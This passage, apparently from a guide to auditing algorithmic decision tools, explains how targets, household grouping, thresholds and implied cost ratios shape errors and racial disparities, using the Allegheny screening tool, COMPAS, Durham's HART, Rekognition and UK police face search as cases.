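There is a sensible case for giving a household the highest score of any child in it. Investigators visit the whole home, and the county required staff to assess every child on a report long before it had the tool. Showing only one child's score could hide a serious danger to a sibling. But the highest score in a group tends to rise with the size of the group, so the rule misses fewer children but exposes large families to more investigations. The rule also changed the racial pattern. When the auditors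 looked at children individually, similar shares of Black and other families received most of the scores. Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of others. Household size does not explain this gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

The developers mostly reported accuracy for individual children. When the auditors measured it for households, which is how the county uses the tool, they sometimes found a lower AUC and more false positives. Anyone making an inventory should therefore check that the published accuracy figure is for the same unit the system acts on.

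The threshold for "high risk" is 18, which at first picked out the riskiest 15% of children's records. In 2018 the developers described a plan to lower it to 16, which would have picked out 25%, or ten more records in every hundred. The county's Department of Human Services reported in 2024 that the rule still used 18 and applied when at least one child in the home was under 16 years old.

Once a household's score crosses the threshold, an investigation is the default, and only a supervisor can stop it. If every child scores 12 or below and is at least seven years old, the software recommends closing the report, but a screener can order an investigation without asking anyone. The county has made it harder to leave a high-scoring family alone than to investigate a low-scoring one. The county had no such low-risk rule before November 2018. The first version required scores below 10 and children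 over 11, and the county loosened both conditions within a year.

In the tool's early period, supervisors overrode the software and stopped nearly a quarter of the investigations it labelled "mandatory". Some did so more often than others, so a family's treatment depended partly on who was on duty. Screeners used their own judgment too. For more than two years a technical fault sometimes showed them wrong scores, and a study of the first year found that their decisions fitted the correct scores better than the ones on the screen. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found a similar pattern. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied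 too heavily on the past and lacked context.

If an inventory lists "a human makes the final decision," it should also record who may override the system, in which direction, how often they do it, and how much one person differs from the next.

### What happened to racial disparities

The county's main defence is that the tool should be compared with what came before it. Screeners used to rely on their own judgment and whatever records they had time to open. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) states that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The tool itself assigned those risk levels, so the comparison is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that the tool measures the right thing. Still, unaided screeners were inconsistent,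 and the developers describe cases that ended very badly after the county had closed one report after another, each time for a defensible reason.

In 2022 the Associated Press, in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, reported a study by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, who calculated that between August 2016 and May 2018 the tool marked 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect, and 20.8% of white children, for mandatory investigation. The county called this "hypothetical" because people make the decisions, and complained that the data were old. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work with new data from the county and again found that the tool on its own would have made more racially uneven decisions than the workers did.

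The most recent and most favourable evidence comes from *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), which compared almost 80,000 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among the highest-risk reports, it shrank by 6 points, or 65%. The gap in removals from home also fell by about half, although that estimate is less certain.

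Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county, so their results deserve a careful reading. The numbers also give some reason for caution. The overall gap in investigations dropped sharply when the tool arrived but later widened again, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. The estimates have also changed over the years. In 2022, an unpublished analysis by the developers showed no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations. The county's 2024 summary, citing a draft of the later paper, gave a reduction of 83% for the highest-risk reports, but the published version gives 65%.

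Other studies mostly found effects in the same direction, but with less precision. A Stanford University team working under contract to the county estimated that the tool and the policies introduced with it removed 32% of the gap in investigations. The Department of Human Services' summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), does not mark that result as statistically significant. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, showed smaller racial disparities among low-risk children, but its estimates were also imprecise.

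These findings can all be true because they concern different questions. The Carnegie Mellon researchers and the ACLU looked at whom the tool flags. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with and without the tool. A tool can flag Black families more often than white families and still show a smaller racial gap than the screeners who use it. On the present evidence, the county is probably right that racial gaps in investigations narrowed, at least among high-risk reports.

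Whether the way they narrowed was an improvement also depends on values. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the change to the default at the top of the scale, and their figures suggest that it led to investigations of high-risk white families whom screeners would previously have left alone. In that group, a larger share of investigations were not followed by a child entering foster care within six months. But false positives fell when measured by whether investigators confirmed any allegation. The researchers argue that children of both races were better off overall, because missing severe maltreatment is so harmful. They also write, however, that they do not know the harms and benefits of an investigation. A parent who considers an unnecessary investigation a serious harm could accept all the paper's figures and still disagree with its conclusion.

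Their result also supports the ACLU's central point, though they did not set out to support it. If the tool's effect comes largely from a default attached to a score of 18, whoever wrote that default made a policy decision.

The tool was still in use in late October 2026, according to the county's web page. In January 2023, WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, carried a report that the US Justice Department was taking an interest in it. A lawyer had filed a complaint on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Neither the department nor the county seems to have published an outcome. A county spokesman did not answer detailed questions about the federal inquiry or the ACLU's criticisms, according to a later Associated Press report carried by ABC 17 News.

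### When the target decides who gets help

The auditors retrained the Allegheny model with less data but kept its target. An older study of American health care shows how much changing the target can matter. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

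The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But at the same level of illness, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. When the model predicted cost, Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, they made up about 27%. Both models predicted reasonably well. (The accuracy test needs some care here, since a model of cost and a model of illness are trying to get different things right. A fair comparison checks how well each one predicts several outcomes that matter, including the other's target.)

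The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the problem. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the bias in that data by 84%. This does not show how quickly any hospital changed its list of patients. New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, and told it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. These events took place in 2019, so they are evidence about that product at the time and about targets in general, but not about what hospitals use now.

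Cost was an easy target because the billing data already existed. Many of the choices in an inventory are made the same way, because people predict what they have records of. Someone has to ask what they would have predicted if they could have had any data they wanted.

### The clinic's inventory

Suppose the clinic follows its own messages through the assistant and comes up with these answers:

| Stage | What the clinic does now | A reasonable alternative | Whose treatment would change |
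|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predicts whether a nurse would call the message an emergency | Predict whether the patient goes to hospital within two days | Patients who need help but avoid hospital would rank lower |
| Data | Uses the text of the message | Add the patient's medical record | Patients with long records would probably rank higher, and new patients lower |
| Grouping | Scores each message separately | Score all of a patient's messages from one day together | Patients who describe their symptoms in several short messages |
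| Threshold | Flags messages at 0.40, or with a listed phrase such as "chest pain" | Flag at 0.10 | 30 more patients with emergencies, and 120 more without, would get a nurse at once |
| Default | Treats unreadable messages as routine | Have a nurse open them | Patients whose messages arrive garbled |
| Override | Lets the night nurse downgrade a flag, but shows that nurse no unflagged messages | Also show the nurse the highest-scoring unflagged messages | Patients who score just below 0.40 at night |

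The fourth row needs no new work, because the clinic already has the figures. For the second and third, someone has to rerun past messages and compare both the AUC and the list of flagged patients. The first is the hardest, because the clinic would need to find out which patients later went to hospital. The last two don't change the ranking, and the clinic could try either for a week and count what the nurses find.

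Beside each row, the clinic should write who made the choice, when, and why, leaving the reason blank if nobody knows it. The clinic may find that a committee debated the threshold for an hour, the vendor chose the data, and a programmer decided one afternoon how to handle messages the software could not read.

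## Working out what a threshold says about the cost of errors

Even if nobody at the clinic remembers why the threshold is 0.40, anyone who knows the number can work out its *implied cost ratio*, the number of false alarms it implies are as bad as one miss. The clinic can then compare that ratio with what its nurses and patients think about missed emergencies.

### From costs to a threshold and back

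*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for labelling cases when some mistakes cost more than others, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. An expected cost is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a message has a calibrated score of *p* and, for now, that correct decisions cost nothing.

1. Leaving the message in the ordinary queue is a mistake only if it is an emergency, so the expected cost is *p* × C(miss).
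2. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is not an emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm).
3. Flagging is therefore better when *p* × C(miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm).
4. The two costs are equal when *p* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)). That value is the threshold, *t*.

Turned round, the formula gives the implied cost ratio:

C(miss) / C(false alarm) = (1 − *t*) / *t*

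The clinic only has to decide how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm, because doubling the weight of both leaves the threshold unchanged. At a threshold of 0.10, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.10, so one missed emergency counts as much as 9 false alarms. At 0.40, it counts as much as 1.5. At the usual default of 0.5, the two mistakes count the same.

People sometimes describe a threshold of 0.5 as neutral. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* (2026), a paper on detecting the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA, calls it a "neutral and interpretable reference point" for reporting results. The word "neutral" does little harm there because the paper also explains that 0.5 gives a missed case of MRSA and a false detection equal weight, and that a lower threshold suits anyone who worries more about missed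 cases.

The assumption that correct decisions have zero cost looks doubtful, since nurses also spend time on real emergencies. Long gives a version of the formula that has the same form but includes a separate value for each of the four possible outcomes. In that version, C(miss) is how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to catch it, and C(false alarm) is how much worse it is to flag a routine message than to leave it unflagged.

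Doctors use the same reasoning to find out what a patient wants. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. He would probably find it easier to name the 20% than the ratio.

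### Checking the ratio against the clinic's figures

Lowering the clinic's threshold from 0.40 to 0.10 catches 30 more emergencies and raises 120 more false alarms, or 4 false alarms for each extra emergency. This ratio differs from 1.5 and 9 because those ratios apply to messages that score exactly 0.40 and 0.10. Of ten messages that score exactly 0.10, for example, one is an emergency and nine are false alarms. The 150 messages between the two thresholds have an average 20% chance of being emergencies, which gives the ratio of 4.

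The total harm at each threshold depends on the ratio a person holds. Here, one false alarm counts as one unit of harm:

| One miss is as bad as | Monthly harm at 0.40 | Monthly harm at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 false alarms | 100 | 175 |
| 4 false alarms | 200 | 200 |
| 9 false alarms | 400 | 250 |

Anyone who thinks a miss is worse than 4 false alarms should prefer 0.10 to 0.40. (Someone whose ratio is exactly 4, and who could pick any threshold, would pick 0.20.)

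The ratio of false alarms to missed emergencies is yet another figure. At a threshold of 0.10, the assistant raises 160 false alarms and misses 10 emergencies, a ratio of 16 to 1. At 0.40, it makes 40 errors of each kind, a ratio of 1 to 1. The ratio depends on the threshold, how common emergencies are, and how well the model distinguishes them from other cases. Forecasters in Philadelphia and Durham used the term "cost ratio" for something close to this, so readers who see the term in a disclosure should check what it means there.

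### How Philadelphia officials picked a ratio

In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to help it forecast murder. Most of its officers supervised 150 to 200 people each, and the department wanted to concentrate on the most dangerous. The forecasts were meant to guide supervision and would not be used to decide who went to prison.

Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, describe several conversations with officials about how bad different errors would be. The officials thought it would be very bad to miss someone who would go on to kill or try to kill. Wrongly flagging someone troubled them much less, because it would mainly mean extra supervision and services, which might do that person good. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", they broadly agreed that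 a miss was about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

Without weighing the errors in some such way, the forecasts would have been useless. Only about 1.1% of the people studied faced a charge of murder or attempted murder within two years, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right 99% of the time. A conventional regression flagged two people out of 30,000 and was wrong about one of them. Berk and colleagues attribute this to the method's difficulty with rare events and curved relationships. The usual threshold of 0.5 probably contributed a lot too, since hardly anyone on probation is more likely than not to face a murder charge.

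The researchers instead used a random forest, a model in which hundreds of decision trees each vote on a case. By trial and error, they adjusted the number of past murder cases in each tree's training sample until the model produced about ten false positives for each false negative. Ratios from 7 to 12 changed the results too little for anyone to object. In about 33,000 cases kept back for testing, the model flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 faced a charge within two years and 2,193 did not. It missed another 198 people who did face a charge.

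These figures suggest that the model flagged more people than the officials' own ratio justified. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9%. Yet only about 6% of the flagged people faced a charge, so even the average flagged person fell short of it. The implied cost ratio was therefore probably 15 to 1 or higher. Tuning the count of errors to 10 to 1 is not the same as counting a miss as 10 false alarms. (Fewer than half of the city's murders seem to have led to an arrest, so some of the "false" positives may have been right, and the real gap may be smaller.)

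The department later built models to forecast a wider range of serious crimes for everyone starting probation. Its leaders again began with 10 to 1, but the trial model put far more people in the high-risk group than the roughly 15% of cases that officers could supervise closely. After several attempts, the leaders settled on about 2.6 false positives for each false negative. They lowered the ratio because they didn't have enough staff for 10 to 1, and were presumably no less worried about violent crime than before.

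The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, announced that these models were "expressly designed to overestimate, rather than underestimate, risk". That admission is clear and useful, but a person on probation would still need to know how much the models overestimate risk, and that the number of available officers helped determine that amount.

### How Durham's HART tool weighed its errors

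Senior police officers in Durham helped decide how to weigh HART's errors before it was built, and its makers spoke openly about the weighting. "Not all errors are equal," Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, said in the University of Cambridge's *helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. HART rated arrested people as high risk if it forecast a serious offence within two years, moderate if it forecast only lesser offences, and low if it forecast none. The police called a rating that was too low a "dangerous error" and one that was too high a "cautious error". By design, HART made roughly two cautious errors for each dangerous one.

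A test on 14,882 arrests from 2013 gave these results, recalculated here per 1,000 arrests from the percentages that Scantamburlo and colleagues reproduce:

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 |
| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 |

On new data, HART made 258 cautious errors and 114 dangerous ones per 1,000 arrests. That is about 2.3 to 1, so the ratio stayed fairly close to its target. The forecasts became less accurate, though, which can happen without moving the ratio much if both kinds of error grow. HART rated as high risk only 53% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, down from 73% in the data used to build it.

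The two-to-one figure also combines errors with different consequences. A moderate rating made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. The errors counted as cautious include the 100 people rated high instead of moderate, who could lose that chance, and the 136 rated moderate instead of low, who could gain it.

News coverage reported that HART's low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time. As Scantamburlo and colleagues point out, the 98% meant only that people rated low risk seldom committed a *serious* offence. A low-risk forecast predicted no offence at all, which was correct for about 79% of them.

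Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, propose a checklist for police forces that use such tools. Urwin and HART's developer, Geoffrey Barnes, co-wrote the paper. A force using the checklist is meant to consider whether it can justify its percentages of false positives and false negatives and, if a tool leans towards avoiding false negatives, its reasons for that.

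In a later comparison covering people arrested in 2016 and 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. But overall accuracy is an odd test for HART because it counts every error equally, which the police had chosen not to do. Low-risk forecasts were closer to what the police cared about, and on those HART scored 78.8% and officers 66.5%. Durham stopped using the tool in September 2020.

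### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula works only with calibrated scores. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so entering its recommended threshold of 25 as 0.25 gives a meaningless ratio of 3. A hospital can instead use the share of patients with scores close to 25 who develop sepsis as *t*. Tuttle and colleagues found roughly six false alerts for each true one, but their count includes patients with much higher scores, so the ratio near the threshold is probably above six. As Long explains, a single threshold can also hide two different ratios if the score overstates the risk for one group.

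The Philadelphia model would mislead an auditor in another way, because the researchers built their unequal weighting of errors into the samples used to train its trees. The trees then decide by majority vote, which looks like a threshold of 0.5 and so like an equal weighting. Elkan proved that a developer can do this for two categories by changing the proportion of negative examples in the training data. An auditor therefore has to ask how the developers prepared the data, as well as what the threshold is.

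Staffing sets many thresholds. Suppose the clinic's nurses have time for 100 flagged messages a month, so the assistant flags the 100 with the highest scores. In an ordinary month the last of them scores 0.40, and the implied ratio is 1.5. In a bad winter, with more emergencies, the last might score 0.60, and the ratio falls to about 0.67. The clinic would then be treating a missed emergency as less bad than a false alarm, in the very month when more of its patients are in danger, although nobody there had changed their mind about anything. This ratio is mostly information about the number of nurses. (How many nurses to pay for is also a value judgment, but often a different person makes it.)

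A single ratio also averages over very different mistakes. Missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a broken wrist, and a missed patient who phones after an hour loses less than one who waits all night. The fortieth false alarm of a night shift may do more damage than the first, because by then the nurse is tired. Misses harm patients, while false alarms mostly take up nurses' time, so the ratio compares losses to different people. Nobody has good figures for most of these losses. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, states that they are impossible to measure in most applications.

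Rights are even harder to fit into this calculation. If needless detention violates a person's rights, many philosophers would object to counting the violation as one more large cost. Long cites the view that numbers in such a case would only express conclusions already reached through a complete moral theory. You can still calculate a ratio from the score at which a court detains people, but it would be wrong to present that ratio as the judges' reasoning, because they may have reasoned about what the state is permitted to do to someone who has not been convicted.

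### A ratio that nobody chose

Suppose a programmer had left the clinic's threshold at 0.5 without thinking about it. The implied ratio would be 1, meaning that missing an emergency is no worse than opening a routine message early. The programmer surely doesn't believe that, so the ratio wouldn't reflect anyone's opinion. It would still accurately describe how the assistant sorts messages, because the assistant would sort them just as someone who did believe it would want.

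Whether this is a value judgment depends partly on how the term is defined. Facts alone did not settle the weighing, and it affects patients, but nobody chose it deliberately. It seems fairest to say the clinic is responsible for the weighing but has not yet judged it. Once the managers have seen the ratio and decided to keep it, they have made a value judgment.

A technical rule for setting thresholds can imply a cost ratio that would surprise the people who use it. One popular rule, the Youden index, picks the threshold that maximizes the share of emergencies caught plus the share of other messages correctly left alone. The clinic has 100 emergencies a month and 9,900 other messages, so each miss lowers this total by 1/100 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/9,900. One miss therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms. If half of all messages were emergencies, one miss would count as much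 as one false alarm. The ratio comes entirely from the base rate, and a statistician could use the rule without noticing this.

Even a ratio that people state openly may not be a settled belief. Philadelphia's leaders named 10 to 1, saw how many people it would flag, and moved to 2.6. People seem to find out which errors they can accept by looking at results, so a report should give the results first. The clinic might write:

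> Each month, at our current threshold of 0.40, the assistant misses 40 of about 100 emergencies and raises 40 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would catch 30 more emergencies and add 120 false alarms. The current threshold makes sense only if missing an emergency is about as bad as 1.5 false alarms. We chose it to suit our night staffing and did not consider that ratio.

The last sentence keeps the ratio from passing as the clinic's opinion, and the rest lets readers disagree with it.

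Some medical researchers already report results for several thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) examines which heart patients should skip a scan and go straight to an invasive test, and gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) explains that at a threshold of 0.05, a missed cancer counts as much as about 19 unnecessary referrals for further checks, and at 0.30, as much as about 2.3. It shows a range because a single threshold would represent only one preference. Readers who disagree with the researchers' preference can look up the results for their own.

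### The design choices behind a tradeoff

All these calculations assume the system is fixed. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, objects to treating a tradeoff between two properties of a model as a conflict between the values those properties are supposed to serve. The paper discusses accuracy against fairness and accuracy against interpretability, but the objection also applies to false alarms and misses. A tradeoff depends on earlier choices about what the model predicts, how people use its output and how both change over time. With different choices, giving up some of one property may harm neither value in practice, or may even serve both.

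The clinic's ratio of 4 false alarms for each extra emergency caught applies only to its current assistant. Adding medical records might let the model catch more emergencies with fewer false alarms. The clinic also relies on nurses' judgment to define an emergency, so if nurses tend to play down some complaint, those patients are not counted among the misses. And after a few months of opening 120 more routine messages, nurses might respond to every flag more slowly, so the lower threshold would help less than predicted.

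Fazelpour does not claim that such changes eliminate hard choices, and expects a wider view to reveal new ones. The clinic still has to set a threshold now. But publishing only "4 false alarms per emergency" encourages patients to argue about the threshold, when they might do better to ask how long messages wait in the queue. If nurses read every unflagged message within an hour, a miss would do much less harm, and 0.40 might be a good threshold.

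## Measuring who bears the errors and reporting changes to the threshold

At a threshold of 0.40, the clinic's assistant misses 40 emergencies a month and raises 40 false alarms. Those totals leave out which patients wrote the missed messages. Suppose some patients write in Spanish, and the assistant scores a machine translation of what they wrote. Split by language, the month looks like this:

| | English | Spanish |
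|---|---|---|
| Messages | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Emergencies | 70 | 30 |
| Emergencies caught | 48 | 12 |
| Emergencies missed | 22 | 18 |
| False alarms | 32 | 8 |

To compare the two groups, the clinic has to turn these counts into rates, and it can do so in several ways:

- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-emergencies that the assistant flags. It is 0.4% in both languages.
- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged messages that really are emergencies. It is 60% in both languages.
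- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of emergencies that the assistant misses. It is 31% in English and 60% in Spanish.

A patient who writes in Spanish about an emergency is nearly twice as likely to be left in the ordinary queue, but the clinic could truthfully report equal results for both groups if it published only the false positive rate (FPR) or the positive predictive value (PPV).

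A table like this should use the operating threshold, since figures for any other setting describe a system that isn't in use. Misses are hard to count because the 40 missed emergencies are spread among 9,900 unflagged messages, so a nurse who reread 500 of those at random would expect to find about two. The nurse would do better to reread all 150 messages that scored between 0.10 and 0.40, which include 30 of the misses, plus a random sample of the rest, and then scale up the count from that sample.

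The published table should show the counts beside the rates. With only 30 Spanish emergencies, a miss rate of 60% is compatible with a long-run rate from about 42% to 75%. The clinic would want several more months of figures before blaming the translation.

Readers also need to know the denominator of each percentage. London's Metropolitan Police use live cameras to look for wanted people. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that at a threshold of 0.6, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and it puts the false positive rate at 0.0003%. That rate is a share of all the faces that passed the cameras, whereas the ten wrong alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts. The first percentage will matter more to a passer-by and the second to somebody officers have just stopped, but readers cannot tell from either who the ten people were.

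### Why the rates usually cannot all be equal

The clinic might hope to even out all three rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who also worked on the Allegheny tool, showed why that is usually impossible. For any group and any threshold,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome, and FPR, PPV and FNR are that group's rates as defined above.

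The identity follows from counting people. Take 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3.

1. The outcome occurs for 500 people. The system misses 30% of them and catches 350.
2. Those 350 make up 70% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people in all, 150 of them wrongly.
3. The outcome does not occur for the other 500 people, so the FPR is 150/500, or 30%.

Now suppose the base rate is 20% in another group of 1,000 people, with the same PPV and FNR. The outcome occurs for 200 of them and not for the other 800. The system flags 200 people, 140 correctly and 60 wrongly, so the FPR is 60/800, or 7.5%. In the formula, only *p*/(1 − *p*) has changed, from 1 to 0.25.

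In both groups a flag is right 70% of the time and the system misses 30% of cases, but a person who will not have the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. To lower that group's FPR to 7.5% without making its flags less reliable than the other group's, the developer would have to accept an FNR of 82.5%, missing about 412 of the 500 cases. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the system never flags anyone wrongly, but real systems seldom meet either condition.

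This limit applies to a given set of scores, so it does not justify every gap. If the clinic bought a better translation program, the assistant might catch more of the Spanish emergencies with no extra false alarms, and no theorem rules that out.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Chouldechova's paper grew out of the argument about COMPAS, the risk tool for American defendants. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica's journalists matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that summer with its own analysis. If a score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as a flag, ProPublica's data give these results:

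| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, of those not arrested again (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, of those arrested again (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, of those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was biased against black defendants, though both had calculated correctly. ProPublica concluded that it was, because black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged as higher risk. Among defendants who were arrested again, white defendants had more often been rated low risk. Northpointe concluded that it was not, because a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more so for black defendants.

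The difference in base rates accounts directly for only part of the gap in false positives. COMPAS also missed a larger share of the white defendants who went on to be arrested. If it had missed 28% of them, as it did for black defendants, and the PPV had stayed the same, the white FPR would have been about 32% according to the formula. A single threshold tends to produce this pattern whenever one group has higher scores on average, because more of that group scores above the threshold, including both people who will offend again and people who won't.

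Which statistic matters more depends partly on who is asking. A judge with a flagged defendant in court wants to know how often flags are right, while a defendant who will not offend again wants to know how likely they were to be flagged anyway.

Long argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant and does not measure fairness. One reason to doubt the measure is that it can improve even when the courts treat nobody better. Suppose the police began arresting many more black people for trivial offences. Most would score low and never be arrested again, so the false positive rate for black defendants would fall. Equal positive predictive values also prove less than Northpointe suggested, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, some flags count as correct only for that reason.

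An honest disclosure in 2016 would have reported both sides' numbers together, perhaps like this:

> Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored 5 or more. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. We could not make all these rates equal because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again overall. We chose to make a score mean about the same for both groups. These figures count arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime.

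The fifth sentence contains the value judgment, and only Northpointe could have confirmed it. The company would also have needed to report the same figures for other thresholds. COMPAS labels scores of 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica combined the two, but a court that considered only "high" scores would make different mistakes.

(Some of the numbers were themselves wrong. Matias Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), showed that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff date correctly to people who were not arrested again but not to those who were, and so kept too many of the latter. This inflates the base rates and the PPVs. It leaves the FPR and FNR alone, because each of those compares people who had the same outcome.)

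### A default that the vendor told police not to use

In July 2018 the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software matched 28 members with photographs of other people. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, so they were about two and a half times as likely as their white colleagues to be falsely matched.

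The ACLU had left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%, which is a measure of how similar two faces look, not the chance that they belong to the same person. Amazon objected that 80% was suitable for everyday uses such as sorting pictures on social media, and that police should use 99%. It reported no false matches in its own test at 99%, which used a much larger collection of faces.

Amazon's objection is reasonable as far as the test goes. Someone who wants to know how the software performs at 99% learns little from a test at 80%. A police force would also need to know how many genuine matches it would lose at 99%, which the exchange did not settle. But Amazon had chosen the default, and its advice could protect people only if police read it and changed the setting. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a prominent customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither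 set nor used a threshold. (Amazon stopped offering the service to police the following year.)

A vendor whose default differs from the setting it recommends should publish error rates at both, since the default determined whose pictures came up in the ACLU's test. A police force should publish error rates at the setting it uses.

### Searching the UK's Police National Database

British police submit a picture of an unknown person, such as a security camera image, and facial recognition software compares it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of the most similar faces whose scores pass a threshold. Independent testers measured errors by group at five thresholds, and the police changed the threshold after hearing the results.

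The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test of the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors or extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not. A search counted as a false positive if it returned anyone when the volunteer was not in the database.

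| Threshold | Present and found | Absent, wrong face returned | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
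| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The six columns on the right break down the false positives by group. News reports mostly quoted the row for 0.80, where the software returned a wrong face almost 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. The gap is real, but the multiple is uncertain because it rests on 60 Black women and 82 white women, and the white women's 0.1% probably represents a single search. At 0.70 the ratio is below 5, but the difference is larger, at 57 percentage points compared with about 10 at 0.80. Readers can't judge the size of the disparity from a ratio without the rates, or from either without the threshold.

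At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it failed to find 13% of the Black volunteers in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A miss may harm a victim whose case goes unsolved, and perhaps the next victim, but it does not harm the person the police are looking for.

A false positive harms somebody in the database, whom the police may now suspect, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory therefore also estimated whose photographs would come up wrongly at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for people from each group in proportion to its arrests. White men would account for about 69% of the searches but 29% of the wrong top candidates. Asian men would account for 7% of the searches and 27% of the wrong candidates, and Black women for 1% and 9%. The test database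 didn't reflect whom the police really arrest, and these shares would change with one that did. The laboratory also points out that the choice of whom to search for can affect the balance among groups more than the software does.

### What the public heard

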